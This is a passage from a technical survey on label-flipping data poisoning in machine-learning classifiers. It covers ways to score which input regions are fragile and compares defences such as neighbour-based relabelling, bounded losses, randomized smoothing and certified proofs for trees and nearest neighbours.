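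Both δ and τ should be higher for wrong classes that are harder to produce. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest wrong class with the easiest. The average δ was higher for the hardest class in eight of the ten, and so was the average τ. Horses were an exception for both scores. The differences were also small compared with the variation between images. For aeroplanes, δ averaged 0.119 for the hardest class and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. Even so, among images with similar EPA, δ and τ separated easier targets from harder ones.

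### Simpler signals

Most designers would rather start with signals that take less compute than 100 training runs. The six-point example shows how much these signals can conflict. The classifier is again logistic regression with λ = 1.3, whose score is f(x) = x, and all three inputs belong to class +. The last column gives the fewest training labels an attacker has to flip to change the input's class.

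| Input | Margin | Nearest training example | Poisoning distance δ | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 away | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 away | 0.35 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 away | 0.10 | 3 |

Margin ranks the inputs correctly here because a boundary that slides along a line reaches the closest inputs first. Distance to the boundary equals the margin in this example, so it gives the same ranking. Poisoning distance makes the input at 10 look the easiest to flip, because a gradient step grows with the size of the input's features. This effect should matter less for images, since pixel values have fixed limits. Local density also suggests that the input at 10 is the most fragile, because it has no neighbours.

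The right answer depends on the classifier. With nearest neighbour and k = 1, flipping one label is enough for each of the three inputs. Margin can also fail in more complicated models, as final confidence did for the aeroplanes in the previous section.

Churn, the disagreement between retrained models, takes as many training runs as EPA but uses only the finished networks. It would miss the glider in the table of made-up predictions, but it is easy to interpret. *UnProjection* (2021) shows how to draw it over a two-dimensional map of the data, so users can inspect the kinds of input on which classifiers differ.

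Influence is the signal most closely related to wrong labels. The method in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) estimates how much relabelling each training example would change the predicted probability for a chosen input, then uses these estimates to look for a small set of examples whose relabelling would reverse the prediction. An earlier section raised the question of whether the size of such a set could be used to rank inputs by vulnerability.

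A related measure provides some support for this. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose *removal* would flip a prediction. The size of this set correlated with the predicted probability but also gave information that the probability did not. The tests used simple text classifiers with a convex loss, meaning one without separate low points, where influence estimates work best.

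Ranking inputs by fragility requires a search that works about equally well for every input. The search finds a set that works, but it may not be the smallest, so a poor search can make a fragile input look safe. Gupta and colleagues' bounds for film reviews would be no use for ranking because they are nearly uniform.

### Maps of the decision zones

Some researchers draw the fragile regions on a decision map, a two-dimensional picture of a classifier's decision zones, because scores for thousands of separate inputs don't show where those regions are. A projection method such as t-SNE first places the training examples on a plane so that similar ones tend to land close together. An inverse projection then turns each pixel of the map into a full input, such as an image of a digit. The classifier labels this input, and the pixel gets the colour of that class.

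*Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2024) adds layers to such maps. One layer shows the distance from each pixel's input to the nearest boundary in the full data space, and another shows the distance to the closest training example. For an MNIST network, confidence was close to its maximum nearly everywhere except along the borders, but the boundary-distance layer showed whole areas close to a boundary in the full space, even where the map showed no border nearby.

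They then took ten points from one of these areas near a boundary, mislabelled them, added them to the 5,000 training examples and retrained the network. They did this for two areas, and the zones on the map visibly changed both times. They used few wrong labels to avoid upsetting the class balance.

Another layer shows sensitivity, which is how fast a class's score changes when the input changes slightly. Ten mislabelled points in a high-sensitivity region visibly changed the map, while one hundred in a low-sensitivity region barely did. The larger group would have disturbed the class balance more, so balance doesn't explain the result.

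Of the published experiments, this comes closest to the controlled test described earlier, but its evidence consists of pictures of the map before and after. The experiment included no repeated runs or clean retraining to show how much of the change is normal. It also doesn't show that wrong labels near a boundary do the most harm, because high sensitivity isn't the same as low margin.

Machado and colleagues also measured accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 without duplicate images. They generated new examples close to the boundaries, labelled them all as class 0, and added them to 5,000 training examples. Adding 2 per cent lowered overall test accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and adding 5 per cent lowered it by 2.2. They did not test the effect of adding the same number of wrong labels away from the boundaries. The 5 per cent attack also added 250 examples to class 0, which would make that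 class half as large again if the ten classes were originally equal in size.

A map can mislead because two dimensions can't preserve all the distances and neighbourhoods in the original data, so neighbouring pixels may stand for very different inputs. Machado and colleagues include a layer that shows where the inverse projection stretches the plane most, and borders there may be misplaced. *ShapDBM* (2026) warns that a poor projection can break the zones into fragments and make a sound classifier look faulty. It reports clearer maps after replacing each input's features with Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

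Most of the data space is not on the map, which is a more basic problem. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, used data with only three features to see where the map's pixels lay in the full space. With all three mapping methods they tried, the pixels formed a curved sheet through the data. The lines on the map show where this sheet cuts through the real boundary. For a decision tree, one class had two separate zones, but only one of the three maps showed both. The sheet was still essentially two-dimensional for data with many more features.

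*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user pull the sheet towards chosen data points to see other parts of the space, but no single view covers everything. A map is a good way to notice a suspicious area, but an area that looks safe on it may have fragile inputs just off the sheet.

### Counting the examples an attacker must insert

In *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2019) measure vulnerability by attacking every training example. They score each one by the number of new examples an attacker has to insert before the retrained model changes its prediction for it.

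One of their two attacks starts from the midpoint between the target and its nearest neighbour in the attacker's chosen class. If the model already puts the midpoint in that class, the attack adds it to the training set with that label and retrains the model. Otherwise, it tries a point closer to the neighbour. Each added example becomes the target's nearest neighbour in that class, and the attack repeats from there. The boundary gradually approaches the target until the model puts the target in the chosen class. The inserted labels agree with the current model, so they may not look wrong.

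Their software displays the score as a coloured bar. Red means the insertions are less than 5 per cent of the training set, yellow means 5 to 20 per cent, and green means more. For a logistic regression trained on 400 e-mails, changing the prediction for one spam message took 51 insertions, or 12.75 per cent. The attack also increased the number of undetected spam messages from 16 to 30. An attack on another message took only 29 insertions and damaged the filter nearly as much.

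The bands were less useful for 400 handwritten 6s and 8s. Under the other attack, which inserts altered copies of existing examples, even the most resistant digit needed insertions of only 3.5 per cent. Every digit therefore fell in the red band, and only the exact counts could rank them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the most resistant digit was vulnerable because it had few neighbours.

This score counts something that matters to an attacker, but it depends on the attack used, and a better attack would lower it. All the inserted points have the same label, so part of the effect may come from class balance. The calculation took about 15 minutes for 400 examples and a simple model. At the same rate, 50,000 examples would take over 31 hours, and the actual time would be longer because each retraining would take longer.

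### When the data may already be poisoned

All these methods work best with clean data, which Xu and colleagues assume the defender has, but someone who suspects poisoning may not have any. Suppose an attacker has already planted enough wrong labels to make networks classify a photograph of a jet as a bird in nearly every run. The photograph's DPS would be high, like that of the head-on jet in the made-up table, so the image would look safe. EPA would reveal the problem only if someone had checked the image's true label.

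Poisoning can also make an input look *more* fragile. After Ma and colleagues attacked the most resistant digit, it lay very close to the new boundary and the model classified it with low confidence. A ranking from poisoned data may therefore overstate or understate an input's fragility.

A designer has a few partial remedies:

- Train the scoring models on a smaller set of examples with carefully checked labels. If the set is too small, predictions will be unsteady everywhere, as they were on TinyImageNet.
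- Compute poisoning distances from a network that someone else has trained. The designer then has to trust the supplier's data instead.
- Use a model trained before the suspect data arrived. Machado and colleagues placed new examples on a map built from older data, and the poisoned ones all lay close to a boundary. They had put them there on purpose, though. Honest borderline examples would land in the same place, and wrong labels far from the boundary would not.
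- Leave out one data source at a time, such as one vendor or one month of user reports, and recompute the scores. If a region's rank depends heavily on one source, that source's labels deserve a closer look.

Each of these methods still relies on some data the designer trusts. A set of inputs with checked labels is probably the most useful, because it makes EPA possible and gives the later tests a reliable reference.

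### A procedure for finding the regions

The pieces above fit together into a procedure. No one has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are only suggestions.

1. **Train about 20 models on the cleanest data available**, with different random seeds, and save their predictions after every epoch. Score only inputs that the models did not train on, because a network tends to fit its own training labels and so looks steady on them. To score the training examples too, split them into five parts and score each part with models trained on the other four.
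2. **Score each input.** Use EPA where the label is reliable and DPS elsewhere. Add the margin and the distance to the nearest training example, which cost little, and the poisoning distance for any wrong class that would be especially harmful. Keep the scores separate for now, since it isn't yet clear which of them work on this dataset.
3. **Group the inputs into regions**, separately within each class. For tables of data, attributes such as occupation make natural groups. For images, cluster the features that feed a clean network's final layer. Positions on a decision map are a poor basis for groups, because neighbours on the map may be far apart in the data. Each region also needs enough test inputs for a reliable result.
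4. **Relabel examples in a few regions and retrain.** For each score, choose four regions from the top of its ranking, four from the middle and four from the bottom. Flip the same number of labels in each, one region at a time, following the controlled design from the section on class balance. With ten seeds per region, that is 120 retrainings for each score, or two hours for a model that trains in a minute.
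5. **Compare the predicted order with the measured one.** The measure is the share of a region's predictions that change, less the share that changes between clean models. If the regions that a score ranks as fragile don't change more than the others, drop the score.

Choosing the number of flips in step 4 takes some trial and error. With too many, every region changes, as nearly all the dogs did with a budget of 1 per cent, and with too few, none does. A designer can begin with five labels and double the number until some regions change and others don't.

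With several scores and only twelve regions for each, one score may do well by luck, so the designer should test the best one again on regions that weren't used to choose it. If retraining a large network that often takes too much compute, the designer can retrain only the final layer, though this misses any effect that wrong labels would have had on the layers below.

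## How can designers protect fragile regions?

Designers can clean the labels before training, limit each label's effect during training, or check at prediction time whether a few wrong labels could have changed the answer. Only the prediction-time checks come with guarantees, and each guarantee covers a narrow kind of attack.

### Choosing which labels to check

Suppose a mail provider has 10,000 labelled messages and enough staff to check 500 of them. An attacker has flipped 50 labels, all in one fragile region that holds 500 messages. The staff will find all 50 if they check that region, but only two or three on average if they check messages at random.

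This only works if the wrong labels lie in the region they affect. In a linear model they may be far away, so it makes more sense to rank the training labels by their influence on the inputs that matter and check the most influential first. It also helps to check some labels at random, because that shows how common wrong labels are overall.

Where data are scarce, collecting new examples can help more than checking old ones. If a region has only five examples, all labelled +, three flips reverse the majority. If the designer adds 20 verified + examples, the majority stays + even if the attacker flips all five old labels. The gain is smaller where the classes truly mix, because the new examples will come from both classes. The designer should also keep the overall class balance roughly unchanged.

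### Relabelling by neighbours

Software can do some of the checking by comparing each label with the labels around it. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) gives a simple rule:

1. Find the example's k nearest neighbours in the training set.
2. Work out what share of them have the most common label among them.
3. If that share is at least a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label.

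Here is what the rule does with five neighbours and η = 0.8.

| Example | True label | Given label | Neighbours' labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, deep in the + zone | + | − | five + | Becomes +, which is right |
| Flipped, near the boundary | + | − | three +, two − | Stays −, which is wrong |
| Correct minority example near the boundary | − | − | four +, one − | Becomes +, which is wrong |
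| Clean, among a cluster of flipped labels | + | + | one +, four − | Becomes −, which is wrong |

The rule works best far from the boundary, where, according to the paper, attackers are likely to flip labels. Near the boundary, it can change correct labels. Suppose the true odds in a region are 60 to 40 in favour of + and the neighbours' labels are independent. About 34 per cent of the − examples will then have at least four + neighbours and be relabelled +, while about 9 per cent of the + examples will become −. This changes the mix from 60–40 to about 68–32 without any attacker. A classifier that only follows the local majority would still give the same answers, but one that could have separated the classes by some finer pattern would lose about a third of the − examples it needed.

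Small groups do worst. With these settings, one or two − examples surrounded by + examples always lose their labels, because at least four of their five neighbours are +. Raising η to 1 protects more of them, but then a single wrong label among a mislabelled point's neighbours blocks its repair.

### Auditing labels with outside features

For images, "nearest" depends on which features the designer compares, and the obvious choice works badly. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested label checks against FLIP, an attack that changes 3 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves the images unchanged. The attacker chooses which labels to change so that the network learns to respond to a hidden mark, although no training image contains it. When the attacker adds the mark to images of one class, the network assigns 99.7 per cent of them to the class the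 attacker wants. Accuracy on ordinary images falls by only about three percentage points.

Dey and Islam scored each training image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. They varied only the features used to find the neighbours. The results below are for an attack that makes the network classify dogs as cats. AUROC is the probability that an image with a flipped label scores higher than one with a correct label, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

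| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| From a network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| From DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| From the same kind of network as in the top row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The poisoned network has learned to place the dogs mislabelled as cats among the cats, so their labels match their neighbours' labels. The clean-label network is only for comparison, since a designer with clean labels wouldn't need the check.

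Another check compares each image with the average features of every class and deletes it if it looks too much like another class. For an attack on trucks, this check deleted 6 per cent of the training set. Only 3 per cent of the labels were wrong, so at least half of the deleted images were correctly labelled. SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's inventors recommend, deleted 20 per cent of the training set and left a less accurate network on which the attack succeeded more often. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack remained after the class-average check.

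Better detection did not always make the network safer. A method called Confident Learning had the higher AUROC on two of the four class pairs, yet on the dog images it left attack success 2.6 times as high as the comparison with class averages did. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a defence by retraining the network on the cleaned data.

The tests cover one kind of attack on one dataset with classes of equal size. A class average mostly reflects the common members of the class, so an unusual but correctly labelled image may look more like another class. The tests don't show how many such images the check deletes, and it could delete a large share of a rare subgroup.

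### Cleaning from verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a few training examples that an expert has confirmed as either clean or poisoned. Most earlier methods use only confirmed clean ones. SAGE compares every other training image with the verified set and computes

score = Σ gⱼ·exp(τ·sⱼ) / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)

where gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean example, sⱼ is how similar the image is to verified example j, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. With τ = 5, an image with similarity 0.9 to one poison, and 0.5 and 0.4 to two clean examples, scores 0.82 out of 1.

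On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks that use no trigger mark. It discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data and kept the attacks' success rate to 5 per cent or less. Having verified clean examples from every class mattered more than having many of them.

These attacks alter images and leave their labels correct, so the results do not carry over to wrong labels. SAGE's score depends only on the image, so flipping a label does not change it. SAGE could still identify a region where the expert has already found several flipped labels, but it would also flag the correctly labelled images there.

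A wrong label, such as "deer" on a picture of a truck, is much easier to spot than a poisoned image whose label is correct. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of such images. The verified set still needs care, because in the same study one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones was enough to make one detector worse than guessing.

### Limiting each label's pull

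If some wrong labels get through, the designer can still choose a training method that limits their effect. Unlike the logistic loss, a bounded loss stops growing as the margin falls, for example

(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. With q close to 0 this is almost the logistic loss, and with q = 0.7 it can never exceed 1.43. The table compares how strongly one example pulls on the weights under each loss, before multiplying by the input x.

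| Margin | Logistic loss | Bounded loss, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

With a bounded loss, a wrong label deep inside a decision zone loses nearly all its influence on training, while one on the boundary keeps more than half. Bounded losses therefore protect better against label flips far from the boundary than against those near it. They also reduce the influence of correct labels that the model has not learned yet. For example, if the model gives a correctly labelled truck a margin of −4, that training point does little to correct the model. Bounded losses also add local minima to the training objective, so retraining may give a different model.

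Trimming goes further and completely ignores the worst-fitted examples, typically a tenth of the training set. On clean data, this discards correctly labelled examples. Trucks make up 2.7 per cent of Dahme's recordings, so trimming could remove all of them if the network fitted them badly.

A heavier weight penalty reduces the influence of all labels at once. In the six-point example, a wrong − at 2.5 moved the logistic boundary to 0.55 with λ = 1.3, but moves it only to 0.19 with λ = 13. Lowering the limit C in an SVM has a similar purpose. The heavier penalty also makes the model's predictions less certain. On the clean six points, it lowers the probability of + at x = 3 from 95 to 71 per cent. No predicted class changes here because the classes are symmetrical around 0, but with less symmetrical data a heavy penalty can leave the boundary in the wrong place.

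### Fragility-aware training

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, use "fragility" for a property of the whole classifier, not of a region. They look for the smallest k such that, for every other dataset one might have drawn,

average loss ≤ target + k × (distance of that dataset from the training data)

The target is slightly higher than the lowest loss ordinary training reaches, by 5 to 15 per cent in the experiments. A small k means the loss rises slowly as the data change.

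The result depends on how one measures distance. The KL version only changes how much each existing example counts. It makes badly fitted examples, which often include mislabelled ones, count more, whereas a bounded loss limits their influence. The Wasserstein version also lets inputs move and labels change. For a linear rule with two classes, if changing a label counts as a large enough distance, this version finds the smallest weights that keep the training loss within the target.

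Small weights limit how much flipping a label changes that example's logistic loss, because the change equals the size of the example's score and small weights keep scores small. Cui and colleagues use this to bound the difference between a finished model's average loss on the true labels and on the flipped ones. The bound does not limit how far the flips moved the boundary during training.

Both versions were tested on two equally common, moderately overlapping classes, with 50 training examples. Each label was flipped with the same probability, between 0 and 30 per cent, which keeps the classes balanced on average. Over 100 repetitions, both versions did better than ordinary training on most measures, except that the Wasserstein version with its loosest target did worse at high flip rates because it fitted the data too loosely. With four classes, it also did worse than ordinary training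 when very many labels were wrong. Bounded and trimmed losses performed about as well as the new methods in the two-class test.

Results on eight small public datasets, most of them medical, are less encouraging. The table shows accuracy averaged over all eight.

| Training | Clean labels | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| KL version | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Wasserstein version | 72.4% | 69.7% |

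The flips lowered accuracy by a little over two points for both ordinary training and the KL version, and by slightly more for the Wasserstein version. On one liver dataset, the Wasserstein version reduced clean accuracy from 68.1 to 59.0 per cent.

Cui and colleagues mainly claim that their approach reduces confident mistakes, which they measure with a Fragility Index. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the Wasserstein version had the lowest index on seven of the eight datasets. However, a low index is weak evidence of protection against wrong labels. Moving every predicted probability halfway towards 50 per cent would halve the index without improving any prediction. Flipping labels also lowered the index for ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets, probably because noisy labels make a model less confident.

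All these flips were random, so the experiments don't show whether the method protects a chosen region. In a neural-network version, training took 43 per cent more passes through the data.

### Votes that survive a few changes

Filters that catch known poisoning attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them, so it helps to have guarantees that hold against any attack that poisons no more than a fixed amount of data.

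Designers can guarantee that a prediction will survive a certain number of changed training examples by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. Suppose there are 101 models and a message gets 56 votes for spam and 45 for legitimate, a lead of 11. Each training example belongs to only one part, so changing it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches from spam to legitimate reduces the lead by two. After five changed examples the lead is still at least 1 and the prediction stays the same, but a sixth could reverse it.

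| Changed training examples | Fewest votes for spam | Most votes for legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 45 |
| 5 | 51 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 51 |

The argument applies to both flipped labels and injected examples, as long as each example is assigned to a part based only on its input. Otherwise, one injected example could change the assignments of all the others.

Splitting the data into 101 parts means each model sees only about 1 per cent of it. With 11 parts the models would be better, but even a unanimous vote would survive only five changes. The problem is worst for rare classes. Dahme's training set had about 182 trucks, so 101 parts would average fewer than two each. Most of the models would probably call a truck a car, and because the guarantee covers only whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is right, the large lead would protect that wrong answer against dozens of changes.

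### Smoothing over label flips

Designers can add random noise to the labels instead of splitting the training data into separate parts. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* starts from the idea of training a huge number of classifiers on the whole dataset, with each label flipped independently with probability q for each classifier. The final prediction is the class that most of them choose. If an attacker has flipped a few labels, the random flips partly hide the difference between the attacked dataset and the original, so classifiers trained on the two datasets can't differ much in their overall votes.

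For two classes, if a share p of the classifiers choose the winner, the prediction survives r attacker flips as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q)))

| Winner's share p | Flips survived, q = 0.1 | Flips survived, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 0 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 11 |

For the same share of the vote, more noise protects against more label flips, but it also makes the classifiers worse and the vote closer. The best noise level, q, depends on the data. A slower calculation gives a tighter bound, which guarantees protection against about twice as many flips.

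The method avoids training all these classifiers by using a linear rule that minimises squared error, whose score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels. A standard inequality then limits how often random flips could push the score over the threshold. With q = 0.0001, a prediction can survive 23 flips only if the losing class gets less than one vote in 10¹⁸⁴, a share too small to confirm by sampling.

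On Dogfish, the set of dog and fish photographs, a simple attack that flipped at most 23 training labels per test image changed more than 99 per cent of an undefended network's predictions. With smoothing, 81.3 per cent of the test images were classified correctly with a guarantee that 23 flips would not change the prediction. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, half of the test images were classified correctly with the same guarantee for 175 flips, about a third of a per cent of the training set.

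Smoothing reduces accuracy on clean data, from 99.1 to 94.5 per cent for handwritten 1s and 7s. In the two-class tests, heavier regularisation improved the guarantees but also moderately reduced accuracy.

The guarantee covers only label flips, and it assumes the attacked labels did not shape the features. The Dogfish features came from a network trained on other kinds of photograph. Strictly, the regularisation strength must not depend on the labels either, although the experiments set it partly from how well the labels fitted. Rosenfeld (2020) notes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that other kinds of noise could give guarantees against other attacks.

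### Proofs for trees and neighbours

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, so it is possible to reason about many training sets at once. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) ask whether a prediction would have been the same without the attacker's examples, when nobody knows which examples were injected.

The paper illustrates the method with 13 points on a line, each black or white, and a tree with a single question, "is x at most 10?" Nine points are on the "yes" side, seven of them white, so the tree classifies the input 5 as white. Suppose the attacker may have injected up to two of the 13 points. One could retrain the tree on each of the 92 possible original datasets, but it is quicker to work with counts. The same question remains a best choice whichever two points are removed. Removing two white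 points leaves five white out of seven on the "yes" side, the lowest possible share, and removing two black points leaves seven out of seven, the highest, so the tree classifies 5 as white in every case.

Antidote is a tool that tries to prove that a decision tree's prediction would stay the same if some training examples had been injected. It can handle larger trees because it follows only the branch that the input takes. In 90 seconds, it proved that one image of a 7 would keep its class if up to 192 of about 13,000 training examples had been injected, a proof that covers around 10⁴³² possible datasets. The tool never wrongly declares a prediction safe, but its estimates are cautious, so it can fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe. The proofs do not cover label flips.

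With k fixed at 5 and five + neighbours, a nearest-neighbour vote stays + after any two label flips, because at least three + votes remain. But designers usually choose k by testing several values on the training data, and flips far from the input can change which value they choose. Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, therefore check the choice of k as well as the vote. They point out that the method for trees does not work for nearest neighbours.

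### Answering only when acceptable rules agree

The guarantees so far are that a prediction will not change. A robustly reliable learner can also guarantee that a prediction is *correct*, if the designer is right about what kind of rule separates the classes. The learner checks every rule of that kind that makes at most b mistakes on the training set, where b is the largest number of wrong labels the designer expects. The true rule is among them, because it makes mistakes only on the wrong labels. The learner predicts a class only if all these rules assign it to the input, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

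This is useless for very flexible rules, since one of them can always make an exception for the input. Blum and Saless, in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, add a limit on how complicated the rule may be. For points on a line, they measure complexity by how many times the class changes from left to right. Applied to the six training points and the input 2.7, the method gives this:

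| Wrong labels allowed | Fewest changes that make 2.7 + | Fewest changes that make 2.7 − |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

If every label is correct, a rule can put 2.7 in the − class only by making a separate − island around it, which takes three changes of class. If one label may be wrong, a rule can instead treat everything above 2.5 as −, which takes two changes. A designer who is sure that the true rule has only one change can therefore rely on the answer + when at most one label is wrong. If two may be wrong, the learner has to decline to classify 2.7.

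The learner will tend to decline to answer in fragile regions, as intended, but a service that must always answer needs a fallback. The complexity limit can also hurt a small group that really is an island. A limit that excludes islands also excludes the correct rule, so the learner may confidently give the wrong class. The basic algorithm retrains for every input, though Blum and Saless describe faster versions for some kinds of rule. Their results are mathematical, so they give little evidence of how often such a learner would answer on real data.

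### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Threat covered | Main cost | Effect on rare groups | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and collecting labels | Noise, flips and wrongly labelled injections | People's time | Good, if they get a share of the checks | Follows from simple counting |
| Neighbour-based relabelling | Scattered flips far from the boundary | New errors near the boundary | Can erase small groups | No guarantee; depends heavily on the features |
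| Auditing with outside features | Label-only backdoors | Deletes many correct labels | Probably deletes unusual members; not measured | Strong on one class pair, partial on three |
| SAGE | Altered images with correct labels | Expert verification | Needs verified examples from every class | Strong for that threat, untested on flips |
| Bounded or trimmed loss | Badly fitted wrong labels | Some correct examples count less | Can ignore them | Similar to fragility-aware training with random flips |
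| Fragility-aware training | Random flips | Up to nine points of clean accuracy | Not measured | No smaller loss of accuracy on real data |
| Voting over separate parts | Any few changed examples | Each model sees little data | Can guarantee wrong answers | Proof |
| Randomised smoothing | Label flips | About five points of accuracy on 1s and 7s | Can guarantee wrong answers | Proof and tests on images |
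| Proofs for trees | Injections | Only works for trees; some safe cases go unproved | Few examples make proof harder | Proof and tests |
| Robustly reliable learner | A limited number of wrong labels | Declines to answer some inputs | Declines often, or errs if the rules are too simple | Proof that depends on the choice of rules |

Several of these defences treat unusual examples as suspect or give them too little weight, which is a problem when the fragile region contains a rare group. Collecting verified examples avoids this problem but is expensive to do everywhere. Guarantees at prediction time can show where to collect them. When the vote on an input is close, the system can pass it to a person instead of answering. The person's decision settles that case and, once checked, adds a correct label where the model had too few.
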